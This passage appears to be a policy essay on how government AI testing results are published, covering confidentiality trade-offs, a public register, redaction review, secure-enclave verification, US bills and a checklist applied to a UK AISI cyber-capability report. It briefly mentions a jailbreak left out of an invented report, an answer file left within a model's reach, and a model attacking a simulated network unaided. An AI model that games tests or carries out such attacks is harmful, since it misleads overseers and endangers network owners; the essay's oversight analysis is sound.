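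In AI research, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides descriptive evidence on the same question. It compared 186 reports that developers issued with their models to 183 later evaluations, many by outsiders, on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reporting was sparse and had declined in some areas, while outside evaluators covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously. The two groups also had different resources and aims, so independence may not explain the whole difference.

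A government testing body depends on access and on its own superiors, rather than on a fee from the developer. In the United States, staff at the testing centre now reportedly answer informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The experiment in Gujarat had no equivalent of that pressure.

### The case that secrecy makes tests better

A reader might accept all of this and still prefer private tests, because they could make the public safer even though it would know less. If confidentiality persuades developers to hand over better versions of their models, testers may find more problems, and developers may fix them before anyone gets hurt.

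Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 models each have a serious problem. Under confidential testing, testers find 90 of the problems and developers fix 80% of those, which makes 72 fixes. If every finding must be published, developers restrict access and testers find only 60. Developers fix 90% of those because of the publicity, which makes 54 fixes. Confidential testing leads to more fixes in this example, and testers in the public system would need to find 80 problems to match it. Which system does better depends on how much publication reduces access and how much more often it leads developers to fix the problems found.

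Privacy might also make the findings franker. Testers may soften a report if they know it will be in the newspapers, and a developer's engineers may stop volunteering what worries them. The Federal Aviation Administration faced a similar problem in 1975, when it set up a scheme for pilots to report their own mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. It removes the names and publishes what happened, which protects the people who report without keeping the dangers secret.

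The Federal Reserve provides a more direct test. In 1993 its interest-rate committee learned that staff had been keeping transcripts of its meetings, and the Fed agreed to publish them after five years. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to compare what members said before and after the change. They found that members conformed somewhat more, as critics of openness predict, but also prepared better, and the benefit seemed to outweigh the harm. A report on an AI model would have to be published sooner than that to be useful, so the loss of frankness in AI testing could be larger.

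The British record is evidence against the strongest version of the argument that developers will withhold access from testers who publish critical results. UK AISI has published critical reports on named American models and still receives new models. It didn't get Mythos 5.1 before launch, but it said the reason was to keep the model inside the United States. This is evidence that developers tolerate the publication of scores, but it is little evidence of whether they would tolerate the publication of working attacks or private advice.

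Comparing access before and after a change in publication rules would give better evidence. A researcher would need to know how many days of testing each developer allowed, whether it supplied a version without safeguards, and how many of the problems it fixed. The halt in American publication in June 2026 would be hard to interpret as a natural experiment with Britain as the comparison, because the new American system for early access began in the same week and the White House later interfered with British access.

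A testing body could run a cleaner experiment itself. It could tell developers that it will publish half of its reports, chosen at random, six months after launch, and that it will reveal the choice at the start of testing one month and at the end of testing the next. If testers and engineers became noticeably more guarded when they knew in advance that a report would be public, the private reports would show it. Governments that cite frankness as a reason for secrecy should be willing to try something like this.

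### A public register and fixed dates

A register would list every model the government has tested, the date testing began, the subjects covered, and whether a report is public, pending or withheld. Each entry could appear on the day the model launches, so that the register wouldn't reveal unreleased models.

In the invented example, a register helps readers a lot when the government tests only half of the models. Without a register, readers can't distinguish between the 580 models with no report, and each has a 15% chance of a serious problem. A register shows that 500 of them were never tested, so their chance is the ordinary 10%, and that the other 80 were tested but have no report, so their chance is 44%. The developers of the 45 models in that second group that have no serious problem would then have a strong reason to ask for publication.

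The register's main drawback is that attackers can read it as easily as customers can, and an entry such as "biology: withheld" shows them where to look. The testing body can reduce this danger by publishing a conclusion, even a brief one, for every subject it tests. It also has to list each test in the register before it knows the result, or officials could leave out tests with embarrassing results. UK AISI already writes down its methods and expected headline statements in advance, though for internal use.

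Fixed deadlines help because silence is hard to interpret while a report might still be coming. If officials had to publish either a report or a notice of withholding within 30 days of launch, a reader would learn almost nothing from silence before the deadline but a great deal from silence after it. A deadline could also lead to rushed work, but the notice addresses this by letting officials meet the deadline without publishing a weakness that nobody has fixed.

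### Reasons for redactions, and people who can check them

The best model for redactions is *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that covers developers' reports. It would let a developer remove text from its published report to protect trade secrets, its safeguards, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer would have to describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the report, keep the removed text for at least five years, and send an unredacted copy to a new official in the Commerce Department. A testing agreement could apply the same rules to the government's own reports.

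If nobody can compare the stated reasons to the missing text, an agency can easily abuse them, for instance by writing "national security" 20 times. Reviewers with security clearance could read both versions and publish only their judgment of whether the public version gives a fair impression of the full one. They would have caught the misleading report on the invented Heron model, which mentioned the model's perfect refusal rate but left out the jailbreak.

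Few outsiders could do this today. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That is a reason to give security clearances to a small panel. It would need far less capacity than a laboratory because it would only read reports. The FRONTIER Act has a workable way to protect the material. It would let developers restrict auditors' notes and copies and require them to read documents on the premises. The government grants clearances and can revoke them, so the panel needs members whom the White House can't easily remove, such as staff of an inspector general or of Congress's audit office.

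### Checking a result without seeing the data

In March 2026 CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. One common tool for this kind of work is a secure enclave, a part of a computer chip that keeps the data inside it hidden even from the machine's owner. The method works roughly like this:

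1. The developer sends its model to the enclave in encrypted form, and the testing body sends its questions the same way.
2. Both sides approve the program that will run the test.
3. The enclave runs the program and releases only the score.
4. The chip signs a statement identifying the program, the model and the questions by their digital fingerprints.

The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train on them, and the testers never hold a copy of the model that someone could steal. A reader can check the signature and know that the score came from that model and that test. But testers often find mistakes by reading transcripts, and a system that releases only a score would hide the fact that somebody left an answer file within the model's reach.

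A digital fingerprint is also useful without an enclave. It is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string. On launch day the testing body could publish the fingerprint of its full confidential report at almost no cost. It would first add some random text to the report so that nobody could use the fingerprint to guess the contents. If it released the report two years later, anyone could recompute the fingerprint and confirm that officials hadn't edited the report since launch day.

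These methods prove that a number is genuine, but not that the test was good or that the testing body published all its numbers. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry, objected that the public can't "scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" that companies meet under the White House framework. Verifying a score wouldn't answer her objection, because the benchmark could still be irrelevant.

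### What the bills in Congress would change

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, is the bill that deals most directly with government test reports, and it would leave their publication optional. It would also write the American testing centre into law. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, with $20 million a year for the centre, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, which he then withdrew.

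The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated three days before the vote, would let the centre's director publish any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". This would be a small improvement, because a named official would make the decision and have clear legal authority to publish. But the director would still work for the Commerce Secretary, and nobody would have to explain a decision to withhold an evaluation. The centre's legal basis would also expire five years after the bill became law, unless Congress renewed it.

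The same text would exempt anything a developer shares with the centre from freedom of information requests and bar the centre from making it public without the developer's consent. It sets no time limit on this protection and doesn't specify whether it would outlast the law. A court would probably find that a score the government measured isn't information the developer shared, but the wording leaves room for argument.

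The FRONTIER Act is better on openness, but it covers what developers publish. Large developers would have an independent audit every year and publish the redacted report within 30 days of receiving it. The public registry described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office would list developers, so it wouldn't show which models the government had tested. According to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the bill, was reworking it in November and might proceed without Obernolte.

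Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make developers give the NSA access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate each model, extendable by another 30. MeriTalk's account mentions no duty to publish the findings. If the law required a test of every covered model, nobody could suppose that a model without a published result had gone untested, and Dye's reply would no longer apply. But readers would still learn nothing if the NSA kept every result secret.

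A framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, would require developers to disclose "material" safety and security risks and to give qualified testers the access they need, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. This could make a serious finding public even if the government did not disclose it, though much would depend on who decides what is material.

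All bills before the current Congress expire when it ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects bipartisan interest in the safety of advanced models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because a Republican president can still veto it.

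### A checklist, applied to one report

UK AISI's April 2026 report on the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview is a good case to practise on because it is fairly detailed but leaves important questions open.

| Question | Answer for the Mythos Preview report |
|---|---|
| Who could block or change the text? | Unknown. The report doesn't give the terms of access. |
| Would the testing body have published a different result? | Probably. It later published a weaker result for Kimi K3 on the same kind of attack. |
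| Did anyone gain from this result? | Perhaps Anthropic, since a strong cyber result also advertises the model. |
| When did the test take place? | Unknown, so readers can't tell whether anyone delayed the report. |
| How large was the sample? | Ten attempts at the full network attack, of which three succeeded. |
| In which direction might the result be wrong? | Both. The model was still improving when its budget ran out, but the network had no active defenders. |
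| What did the report leave out? | Results on biology and on safeguards, if UK AISI tested them. |
| Does independent evidence agree? | Yes. CAISI later gave the model the highest score of four on a public hacking benchmark. |

The report is trustworthy on its main point, that Mythos Preview can sometimes carry out a long attack on a simulated company network without human help. Selective publication probably didn't produce that result, because the testers described failures as well as successes and a second government found the model similarly capable on a different test. The 30% success rate is much less trustworthy because it comes from so few attempts.

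Readers can infer very little from the subjects a report leaves out. Outsiders don't know whether UK AISI tested the model's safeguards or its knowledge of biology, so a reader has little reason to change their view of either. A hospital's security team could reasonably use the report to prepare for attackers with this level of skill, but the team would need another source to learn whether Anthropic's safeguards would stop them.
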